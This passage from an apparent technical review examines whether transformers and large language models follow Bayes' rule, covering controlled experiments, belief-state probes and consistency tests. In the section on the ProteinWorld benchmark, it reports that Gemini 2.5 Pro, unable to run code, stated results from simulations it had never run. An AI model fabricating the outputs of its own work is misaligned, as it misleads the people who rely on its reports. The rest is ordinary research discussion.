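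### Marr's levels

Griffiths and colleagues also say that most Bayesian models describe the problem people solve and its ideal solution, not the process in their heads. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's view that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrates the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some form, such as decimal digits, and follows a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the level of implementation, gears or electronic circuits perform the steps. Different procedures can produce the same sum, and each can run on different devices.

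Marr compared the computational level to aerodynamics, which helps explain how birds fly but not how their muscles and bones do it. Griffiths and colleagues observe that Bayes' rule makes the levels easier to confuse, because it defines the right probabilities and can also serve as a procedure for computing them. They add that exact inference would be impossible in most realistic problems, so people can at best approximate it.

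Bowers and Davis (2012) replied in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* that many researchers had claimed more than this. Körding and Wolpert, for example, had written that near-optimal behaviour makes it likely that the nervous system has mechanisms for Bayesian computation. By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that some researchers use Bayesian models only as a yardstick. Bowers and Davis doubted that this use was worth much, and suspected that stating this modest view clearly would have caused far less excitement.

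For neural networks, matching belongs to the computational level. Encoding and updating belong to the algorithmic level, and the attention heads and weights that carry them out belong to the implementation level. Coherence is too weak even to identify the problem the network solves, and the training claim is about how the network came to be. Inferring a Bayesian mechanism inside a network from its accurate forecasts is therefore the exact counterpart of Körding and Wolpert's inference.

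The levels also show a gap in both popular inferences about understanding. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that calling language models pattern-matchers describes their task but almost nothing about their algorithm, like calling a river "just gravity acting on water." Calling them "only Bayesian statistics" has the same defect when the evidence is that their outputs match Bayesian predictions. Anyone who infers understanding from that evidence must also attribute it to the table of coin forecasts or explain what else understanding requires.

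Kelly considers the computational level clear enough, since the model predicts the next token, but He and colleagues think researchers have neglected it, and they are right that there is more to say. "Predict the next token" is the same task for coin flips, biographies and proofs, but the hidden structure of each source makes its tokens hard to predict. A Bayesian model with a stated family and prior is a hypothesis about that structure.

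### Why matching says little about mechanism

Haefner and colleagues suggest that a highly flexible network could come to compute with probabilities through long experience of natural tasks alone. To perform well, it must rely less on evidence when the evidence is poor, and training reinforces whatever has that effect. The proof makes this precise for prediction under log loss, where every departure from the posterior predictive raises the average loss. This applies equally to a transformer, an LSTM and a program that fills in a table.

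A good match with the exact forecasts can be only weak evidence that a network updates a posterior internally. Suppose a researcher thinks a well-trained network is equally likely to do this or something else. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a network of the first kind would match the exact forecasts 95 percent of the time and one of the other kind 90 percent of the time, since training pushed both towards the same answers. By Bayes' rule, observing a match raises the probability of internal updating from 50 percent to about 51.

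Errors can be far more informative. Griffiths and colleagues remark that a correct account of a mechanism should fit behaviour better than a correct account of its function, because the mechanism's limits cause departures from the ideal. For example, after ten flips that alternate between heads and tails, the exact forecast for the two-coin bag is 0.5, and a network that adds and subtracts bits will give it. The forecaster that looks up the flips in its 10,000 stored sequences will usually forecast 0 or 1, because only about one of those sequences is likely to begin with the same ten flips.

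## Small transformers tested against exact Bayesian answers

Nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive for English text, so the strictest tests of the matching claim use small networks trained on artificial sources. In *In-Context Learning and Bayesian Inference*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal tested transformers that learn mathematical functions from examples. Where they could calculate the Bayesian answer, large enough transformers came close to it. Researchers have since measured the agreement more precisely, tested networks on sources they never trained on, and looked for the posterior inside the network.

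### Wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues call their tasks Bayesian wind tunnels because conditions are controlled and the right answer is known at every step. One task uses a bijection, a hidden rule that pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network receives an input, predicts its output, then receives the correct output and the next input. Each training sequence uses a new random bijection from the 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possibilities. Agarwal and colleagues report 100,000 training samples, though their description of the training procedure implies 9.6 million. Either number is far too small for memorisation to help.

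At step k, the network has already seen k − 1 outputs. None of them can occur again with a new input, so the remaining 21 − k outputs are equally probable. The entropy of a forecast measures its uncertainty. It is the expected log loss if the forecast's probabilities are right, and for n equally probable options it is log₂ n bits. The correct entropy at step k is therefore log₂(21 − k) bits, which falls from 4.32 bits at the first step to 1 bit at the nineteenth. Over 2,000 new bijections, the transformer's entropy differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits.

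A forecast can have the right entropy and still be wrong. At step 11 of the bijection task, ten outputs have appeared and ten have not. A network that divided its probability equally among the ten that have appeared, which are now impossible, would have the right entropy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compare the full forecasts, using KL divergence and total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event. But the two figures are inconsistent for both the bijection task and the hidden Markov task, so at least one in each pair must be wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance cannot exceed the square root of half the KL divergence (measured with natural logarithms). For the bijection task, that limit is 0.020 and the reported distance is 0.027. For the hidden Markov task, the limit is 0.007 and the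 reported distance is 0.018. The network probably does favour the right outputs, since training would have penalised anything else heavily.

The bijection task is also easier than it seems from the 20! possible bijections. A program could solve it by crossing off each output as it appears and dividing the probability equally among the rest, without representing any bijection. A shortcut like this could explain the network's success, although memorisation can't.

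The hidden Markov task requires more calculation. Each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. A header lists the model's probabilities, so the network only has to track the hidden state. After each symbol, the exact method uses the transition probabilities to predict how likely each state is, multiplies each result by the probability that the state would emit the observed symbol, and rescales the products to add up to 1.

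A transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50. Agarwal and colleagues consider this strong evidence for a general step-by-step procedure, because the error grows smoothly and doesn't jump after the twentieth symbol. That seems too generous, since the error at 30 symbols is more than 160 times the error at 20, and a network that repeated one accurate step would not deteriorate so fast. The network clearly remains useful beyond its training length, but some of its precision must be specific to the lengths it trained on.

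They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, Mamba and an MLP. Mamba is a newer design that carries a running memory from token to token, as an LSTM does, but uses a different rule for what to keep. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary layered network with neither attention nor memory, and it was given the whole context at once. In a third task, which tested recall, the network read a list of paired items and then had to give the partner of one of them.

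| Network | Bijection task, entropy error | Hidden Markov task, entropy error | Recall task, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | Chance level |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference consists of separate abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, following a hidden state as it changes, and retrieving stored items by their content. In their view, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two and LSTMs have only the first.

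The results depend too much on training to support such a neat conclusion. The transformer in the table has an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, about 650 times that of a transformer of almost the same size that Agarwal and colleagues tuned for the task. That difference is far larger than the gap between the table's transformer and Mamba. The LSTM's failure is also hard to reconcile with the GINC experiments, in which an LSTM did better than the transformers on prompts from hidden Markov models. Agarwal and colleagues limit the comparison to what each network learned under their training procedure. The table does show that three quite different designs can come very close to the exact uncertainty in the bijection task.

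### Predicting a network's mistakes

Feder and Urbanke's *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares transformers with a predictor it calls informed Bayes, which is given the family of sources and the prior but not the particular source that generated a sequence. Informed Bayes is the exact Bayesian predictor for the training data, and the paper uses it to predict how a trained network will behave, including on kinds of data absent from its training.

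Their simplest experiment uses the two priors from the earlier coin example. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with every bias equally likely, then tested both on the same sequences from coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8. The first network should do better because its prior matches these coins. Over 256 predictions, the exact predictor with the two-coin prior saves a total of 2.290 bits over the one with the uniform prior. The first network saved 2.293 bits over the second, with a standard error of 0.015. Learning only to count heads would not produce this difference, so the networks must also have learned their priors.

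A harder experiment hides a structure in the tokens. The sequences are like a canteen diary that records the weather, wet or dry, and the dish of the day, one of eight. Each depends only on its own value the day before. The diarist writes each of the 16 combinations as a single letter, using a code that changes with every diary. A predictor that treats the letters as unrelated has to estimate 240 probabilities, but one that infers the code needs only 58. The exact predictor averages over all 259,459,200 codes that differ in more than the names of the dishes and the weather.

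Feder and Urbanke measure regret, which is the extra loss per token compared with a predictor that has the true source. After 1,024 tokens, the regrets were:

| Predictor | Regret, bits per token |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayesian predictor that treats letters as unrelated | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Informed Bayes | 0.038 |

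The two-layer networks did no better than a predictor that ignores the hidden structure, while the eight-layer networks used nearly all of it. The eight-layer networks also trained on four times as many sequences, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth.

The tests so far used sources from the training family, where training pushes every network towards the same answers. Feder and Urbanke also worked out what informed Bayes would do with sources outside the family, and tested networks on them without changing the weights. In the most revealing case, they trained a network on 64 labels, each standing for a pair of values that could each take eight possibilities. This time the code was the same in all sequences, so the network could learn it during training. For the test, they shuffled the labels at random.

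The swapped sequences are as regular as before, because each label still has fixed probabilities of being followed by each other label. A learner that counted these successions would get better and better, and its regret would eventually approach zero. Informed Bayes can't do this. It still reads the labels by the old code, and its prior gives no probability to sources in which the two values depend on each other. Its regret therefore approaches

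H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where U and V are the two values in the current label under the old code, and U′ and V′ are those in the next. The first two terms give the uncertainty that remains when each value predicts only its own successor, and the last gives the uncertainty that remains when both values together predict both successors. The difference is information that the predictor's assumptions prevent it from using, however long the sequence. The two-coin forecaster faced with a fair coin is in the same position.

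For one group of test sources, the formula gives a lasting regret of 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes had a regret of 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. A regret of 2.3 bits means the network typically gives the next label only about a fifth of the probability it should. For a group of less predictable sources, the formula gives a lasting regret of 0.966 bits, and the measured regrets were 1.039 for informed Bayes and 1.040 for the transformer.

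This is much better evidence than a match on the training family. Sequences like these practically never occur in training, so the training loss didn't require the network to make the same serious mistake as the exact predictor. The network could even have adapted better than informed Bayes did.

However, the result doesn't distinguish Bayesian updating from other methods. A program that kept separate counts for the two values and multiplied the two forecasts would have the same lasting regret without computing a posterior over sources. The network evidently continued to treat each label as two independent parts. Feder and Urbanke state this limit explicitly: "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

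They also changed the source partway through a sequence, replacing the transition probabilities for one or both of the two values after 256 tokens. Because log loss adds up over independent parts, two changes should add twice as much loss for informed Bayes as one. Doubling the extra loss from one change gives 0.345 bits at token 1,024, and the measured extra loss from two was 0.350 bits. This again supports the separation into two parts, since any predictor that treated the parts separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

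A test with unfamiliar tokens is harder to explain by simple counting. In one family of sources, some tokens are more popular than others, and this affects what follows every token. When a token occurs for the first time, the sequence contains no example of what follows it, but the successors of the other tokens provide a clue. Eight-layer transformers used this clue almost as well as informed Bayes, with differences below 0.015 bits. In the most difficult case, a predictor that used only token frequencies was 0.211 bits worse than informed Bayes, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse. Another network, trained on a family without shared popularity, correctly ignored the other tokens and gave all possible successors nearly equal probability.

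Feder and Urbanke also measured how much copying helps prediction. When a token recurs, it may help to raise the probability of whatever followed it before, as an induction head does, but in some sources the order of the tokens carries no information. To measure the gain from using order, they compared a transformer trained on normal sequences with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn only frequencies. Where order was uninformative, looking for patterns in it made predictions slightly worse for both the transformer and informed Bayes. For one kind of source with informative order, the gain after 64 tokens was 0.263 bits for the transformer and 0.262 bits for informed Bayes.

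These networks are all small, with at most 26 million weights and vocabularies of at most 64 tokens. At this scale, the exact predictor forecasts both how well a network does and where it goes wrong.

Researchers can extract a posterior from a network's outputs alone by having it continue the same prompt many times. With the two-coin bag, an exact predictor that has seen two heads and then generates its own flips will settle at about 80 percent heads in 16 of every 17 continuations and at about 20 percent in the other one. The fractions 16/17 and 1/17 are the posterior probabilities of the two coins. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses long continuations to recover the implicit priors and posteriors of small transformers, and compares them with the exact ones. A posterior recovered this way describes the network's forecasts, so it need not exist as a separate quantity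 inside the network.

### Belief states in the residual stream

Researchers have to examine a network's internal vectors to find out whether it encodes a posterior. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on hidden Markov models and looked for belief states, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of a source, given the tokens so far. The term comes from the theory of prediction and doesn't imply that the network believes anything in the ordinary sense.

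If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after token x the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains, for each pair of hidden states, the probability that a process in the first state emits x and moves to the second. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x, as in Bayes' rule. The formula accounts for the new evidence and the change of hidden state in a single step.

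One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are the three places in this cycle. Suppose an observer joins at a random moment and sees 01. If the 0 had been the random digit, another 0 would have followed, so the 0 and 1 must be the fixed ones and a random digit comes next. If the observer sees 10, either digit is equally likely to be the random one, so the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

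After either 01 or 10, the forecast for the next digit is fifty-fifty, but the belief states differ. If the next digit is 0, the one following it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that remembered only its last forecast could not tell the two cases apart.

The main experiment used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state here consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Each token moves the point, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. A network would be unlikely to contain such a pattern by accident.

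Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the exact belief state from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream at each position. A decoder like this, which only multiplies the numbers by fixed coefficients and adds them up, is called a linear probe. The probe's outputs formed the fractal when plotted.

With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might produce a convincing picture by chance. Shai and colleagues therefore fitted the probe on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest, where it was about as accurate as on the first group. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to the inputs, the probe's outputs clustered at the centre of the triangle. They also applied probes at different stages of training, and the fractal became sharper as the network's predictions improved.

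A test on Mess3 can't distinguish a network that represents belief states from one that represents only next-token forecasts, because each belief state has a different forecast and can be calculated from it. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. RRXOR has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast.

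The probe could not recover the belief states of RRXOR from any single layer, but it could when given the vectors from all layers together. Shai and colleagues then measured the distances between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. Distances between the exact belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in these distances (R² = 0.95), whereas distances between next-token forecasts accounted for only 31 percent. The network therefore kept distinctions that make no difference to the next token but can affect later tokens.

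Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves RRXOR perfectly but has no linear representation of the belief states, so perfect prediction doesn't require one. Experiments showed that training produces one anyway, which the proof about log loss could not have established.

### Probes and interventions

Besides leaving open whether a network uses the information, a successful probe doesn't prove that the network learned it during training. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, demonstrates how much this matters. X trained two-layer transformers on a hidden Markov model with four hidden states and six symbols, and varied how clearly the symbols reveal the state. X then fitted linear probes to the trained networks, to identical networks with random weights, and to a plain record of the last four tokens. These are the average KL divergences between the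 exact belief states and the decoded ones, where lower is better:

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Moderately | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference, and the last four tokens alone did as well or better. This is because the belief state depends mostly on recent tokens when the influence of earlier ones fades quickly, and even a network with random weights carries information about recent tokens. Shai and colleagues reassigned the belief states at random as a check, but this can't reveal the problem because an untrained network would pass too. Their comparison across stages of training is a better safeguard, and so is the RRXOR result. X's findings come from a different process and don't overturn theirs, but they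 show that a high R² on its own is poor evidence.

X also tested whether the trained networks use the information. It sorted their internal vectors into four groups, roughly one for each hidden state, and replaced the vector at one position with a vector from another sequence. Replacements from a different group changed the forecast more than replacements from the same group. The difference in KL divergence was 0.227 when the symbols revealed the state clearly, 0.072 when they revealed it moderately and only 0.002 when they barely revealed it. So the networks use something like the hidden state, at least when the evidence for it is clear.

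Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, carried out a more exact intervention, using data from two simple processes in a loop, where each one's output is the other's input. They prove that if the two processes' hidden states start out independent, an ideal predictor can keep a separate belief state for each. For ten processes with three hidden states each, this needs only 20 numbers, while a single joint distribution needs 59,048. The transformers kept the belief states in different directions of the residual stream, and linear probes recovered them almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992.

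Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the encoded belief state of one process with the belief state that a different history would have produced. The forecast should change to the one that follows from the new belief state if the mapping is right, and stay the same if the network does not use this part of the vector. The replacement closed about 98 percent of the gap between these two forecasts. Mixing the old and new belief states produced intermediate forecasts, which suggests that the network had learned a general relation between belief states and forecasts instead of memorising individual cases. The method did not work well for some other processes.

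Where the method works, it meets the condition that Haefner and colleagues add to decoding, that later computations use the encoded state as the mapping predicts. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found belief states in six publicly available language models, but they point out that the next-token forecast is a component of the belief state. Changing the belief state usually changes the forecast too, and this alone could account for the effect on the output.

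A researcher could separate the two using the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit, by replacing the belief state that follows 01 with the one that follows 10. The forecast for the next digit should stay at fifty-fifty, but if that digit is 0, the forecast for the digit after it should change from a certain 0 to a certain 1. Balcells and colleagues made changes that preserve the next-token forecast and detected their effects in later layers, but they consider it unresolved whether the extra information influences predictions at later positions.

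### How attention computes a belief state

Finding a belief state in a network doesn't show how the network computed it, and Shai and colleagues state that they did not test for Bayesian updating. In the formula for belief states, each one depends on the one before, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once. This causes no difficulty with the two-coin bag, because the order of the flips doesn't matter and a simple sum gives the exact answer. In a hidden Markov model, the order of the tokens matters because the state can change between them.

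Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer copes with Mess3. They examined its vectors after attention but before the small ordinary network that completes the layer. At that stage the points already formed a fractal, but not the one that exact belief states form. A different formula accounts for its shape:

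P(S) + Σₛ [P(S | zₛ) − P(S)].

Here S is the hidden state at the current position and zₛ is the token at position s. The formula starts from the probability of each hidden state without any evidence. For each token so far, it then adds the correction that would be right if that token were the only evidence. Corrections from older tokens are smaller because the process has had more time to change state. In one experiment, the correction shrank to 55 percent of its size with each step back, and the trained network's attention weights fell at the same rate. The formula also predicted the vectors that attention moved between positions.

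Adding separate corrections is only an approximation because it ignores interactions between the tokens. The resulting sums are not themselves posteriors, but the second half of the layer transforms them into something very close to the exact posterior belief states.

In ordinary Bayesian updating, the posterior after one token becomes the prior for the next. A one-layer transformer can't do this, because its attention reads the vectors that enter the layer, and the belief state at each position is complete only at the end of the layer, when no other position can use it. The network has to compute every belief state afresh from the whole context. It meets the encoding claim but not the updating claim in the strict sense.

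A deeper transformer can build on partial results, because each layer can use what the layers below it computed at earlier positions. Agarwal and colleagues found signs that their hidden Markov network relies on this. When they trained a version without attention in the top two layers, its error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50, not far below the maximum possible entropy of 2.32 bits. But such a chain of results can't have more steps than the network has layers. Their network has nine layers and tracks the hidden state through 20 symbols, so it must combine several symbols within a layer rather than apply the update formula to one symbol at a time.

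## Whether large language models follow Bayes' rule

The small transformers came close to Bayes' rule on sources for which researchers could calculate the exact Bayesian forecasts. Researchers can't make the same comparison for a model trained on the internet, because nobody knows the family of sources behind its training text or their prior probabilities.

Researchers can test whether a language model follows Bayes' rule by giving it a problem whose prompt states the prior and the likelihoods. They can also check whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, which doesn't require a known correct answer.

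### Problems that state the prior

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented a branch of biology called ProteinWorld. Each of its five worlds has eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, all with made-up names so that a model can't rely on facts from its training. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class, the distributions that link classes to measurements, and the results so far. The model chooses experiments and outputs a posterior after each result.

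Filbry and colleagues tested five models, and none updated accurately when it had to answer immediately. By the end of a run, the models gave the right class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability.

Three of the five models have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. With this mode on, their posteriors were almost exact, no matter how many results they had to combine. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did as well as exact Bayesian calculation. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

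A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the likelihoods, so the solver has to estimate them by simulating many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but when it could not run code, it reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a sound simulation and matched the Bayesian reference. The model dates from 2025 and later models calculate more reliably, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

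These results support the matching claim for models that reason, on problems that state all the numbers. They also fit the updating claim, though in an unusual way, because the models apply Bayes' rule explicitly in their written steps. But a model can do this as a student applies a textbook formula, so its next-token probabilities may not obey the rule when the prompt contains no numbers. The poor results without reasoning are a reason to doubt that they do.

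Telling a model to use Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that it will. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' stated posteriors correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, but every model deviated from them, even when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating.

### Coin flips

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 flips of a coin, one per turn of a conversation. It recorded each model's probability of heads after every flip and compared it with the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior, (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in n flips. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished coins with different biases more clearly. But smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while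 larger models' forecasts often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

A different prior does not explain this well. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a uniform prior gives a forecast of 0.745, and adding ten imaginary heads to that prior raises the forecast only to 0.768. To forecast something close to 1, a Bayesian would need a prior that practically ruled out coins with a bias of about 0.75. The smaller models' forecasts also changed visibly when the models received all the flips in one prompt, although the evidence was the same.

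In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested models with up to 12 billion weights. All the models whose priors they measured favoured heads before seeing any flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly affected the base models, which generally still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent. Actual flips had far more influence, and three were enough to improve the forecasts noticeably. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models deviate from Bayes' rule mainly because of bad priors rather than bad updating.

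Another of their experiments makes this hard to accept. They changed the coin's bias from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips, and found that ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the models' forecasts. A modified rule fitted better, in which the running counts of heads and tails are multiplied by a factor γ before each new flip is added, so old flips lose their influence. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary updating. The best value for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.88, at which the total count levels off at 1/(1 − 0.88), or about eight flips' worth of evidence. For the version trained to follow instructions, it was 0.47, or about two flips' worth.

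If the coin is fixed, a forecaster who discounts old flips updates wrongly and can never learn the coin's bias precisely. But someone who expects coins to change should discount old flips, and this coin did change. The discounted rule is therefore compatible with Bayesian updating under a suitable prior. However, Gupta and colleagues fitted the discount factor γ to each model afterwards, which is the same freedom that critics of Bayesian psychology complained about. Their result only loosely supports the matching claim, and they don't claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

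### Agreement among a model's own probabilities

Every language model is coherent in the sense that its next-token probabilities come from one distribution over sequences. Bayes' rule for propositions requires more, because a text can present the same two facts in either order. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use the example of someone who names a favourite author and also remarks, "I prefer reading social observers." By the ordinary rules of probability,

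P(author) × P(remark | author) = P(remark) × P(author | remark).

In a language model, the left side is the probability of a text that names the author first, and the right side is the probability of a text that begins with the remark. The model's design does not guarantee that these two probabilities are equal.

Imran and colleagues compared pairs of authors, such as William Shakespeare and Jane Austen. They measured how far a remark shifted a model's odds between the two, and how far the model's own likelihoods implied the odds should shift. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two shifts rose from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion weights. Larger models were generally more consistent, but every model shifted its odds too little. For that version of Qwen, the slope of the actual shift against the implied shift was 0.48,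 so when its likelihoods implied a sixteenfold rise in the odds, the odds rose about fourfold. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, so the real shortfall may be smaller.

Filbry and colleagues ran a similar check with the game of twenty questions, in which the model has to identify an animal. They used the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal to calculate what its posterior should be. Models without reasoning soon became inconsistent, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

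They also asked models about future events and looked for contradictions. For instance, a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95 percent than a rating of at least 90 percent. Anyone who sets betting prices using contradictory probabilities can be made to lose money whatever happens. When the related questions came in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half the cases for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. A model can adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones, so the agreement seems to arise within the conversation and is not good evidence of a stable set of probabilities stored in the weights.

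*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that the posteriors GPT-4o and Claude stated were broadly accurate given the models' own priors and likelihoods, though with significant deviations. But 99 percent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 percent of Claude's were infinite, which means that the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then makes the other hypothesis certain, whatever the prior, so the agreement shows little about how a model weighs evidence that is possible under both.

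### Exchangeability and the martingale test

Observations are exchangeable if they are equally probable in every order. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, so two heads and then a tail are as probable as a tail and then two heads. Conversely, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, anyone who treats an endless series of flips as exchangeable forecasts exactly like a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. Researchers can therefore test for this kind of Bayesian forecasting without knowing the prior.

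Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property: today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make after the next observation. With the two-coin bag, the forecast of heads after two heads is 13/17. Another head would raise it to 0.7908, and a tail would lower it to 0.68. The next flip is heads with probability 13/17, so the expected forecast is

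(13/17)(0.7908) + (4/17)(0.68) = 0.6047 + 0.1600 = 0.7647,

which is 13/17 again. New evidence will move the forecast, but a Bayesian can't expect it to move up or expect it to move down.

A forecaster who commits the gambler's fallacy fails this test. After a head, the forecaster gives another head a probability of 0.3. The following forecast will be 0.3 if a head comes and 0.7 if a tail comes, so its average is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, above the current 0.3. The forecaster's probabilities are still coherent, so passing the test requires more than coherence.

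Falck and colleagues use the example of a medical trial to explain the practical importance. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have finished the trial, and a language model generates results for the other 50, one at a time. If the model's average forecast drifts as it generates them, its estimate of the treatment's effect has changed without any new evidence.

The experiments tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. Each model received real observations and then generated its own.

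| Data | Observations given | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 or 100 | Most models passed at 25, with GPT-4 the main exception; failures were more frequent at 100 |
| Numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | All the models shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

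A model fails if its result lies outside the range that contains 95 percent of a Bayesian reference model's results. A failure is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the drift may still be too small to matter in practice. Falck and colleagues also measured how fast uncertainty shrank as the models received more flips. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate.

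They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is right if the hypothesis is that the model does exact Bayesian forecasting of exchangeable data. But a model could follow Bayes' rule and still fail the test if its prior allowed for the coin to change or for a person to have made up the flips, because it would then have no reason to treat the flips as exchangeable. A language model's forecast for any fixed flip, such as the hundredth, automatically has the martingale property because the model's probabilities are coherent. A model can fail the test only because "the next flip" is a different flip each time. The test is therefore evidence that the model doesn't match Bayesian forecasting with the right assumptions about the data, but it leaves open whether the model matches Bayesian forecasting with some other prior.

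The drift may also depend on the task. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. This is almost the reverse of the coin experiment, in which short continuations mostly passed and long ones often failed. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

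### The cost of order effects

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data, but argue that the practical question is how much this raises log loss. They divide a model's extra loss, averaged over different orders of the same examples, into the loss that remains after averaging the forecasts for all the orders and the loss added by using just one order. Suppose the exact forecast is 0.76 and the model gives 0.80 for one order and 0.72 for another. The averaged forecast is exact, and using a single order adds only about 0.006 bits of loss per prediction on average.

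The measured losses were also small. After 256 observations from a source with two symbols, Qwen 2.5 lost 0.020 bits per prediction compared with the Bayesian forecast in its 7-billion-weight version and 0.011 bits in its 14-billion-weight version. Chlon and colleagues had mixed in a small uniform probability to prevent extreme losses. The models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to raw frequencies, especially after few observations, when a raw frequency can give unseen symbols a probability of zero. However, frequencies calculated after adding one to each count worked about as well as the Bayesian reference, as expected, since this rule is the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior. The results therefore support approximate matching on simple sources, but can't show whether the models use an internal posterior or a simple count.

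Chlon and colleagues attribute the order effects to position encodings, the signals that represent each token's position in a transformer. In small transformers without these encodings, reordering the observations made no difference beyond rounding error, while each of four kinds of encoding produced order effects. The first result was inevitable because the design of the network without encodings ignores order.

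Their experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B is more informative. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21. However, the forecasts became slightly worse, and in a task where the first example had a special role, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66. The order effects evidently come from position encodings, but a language model needs these encodings to read text at all. It is still unclear why training did not teach the model to ignore position when the order is irrelevant.

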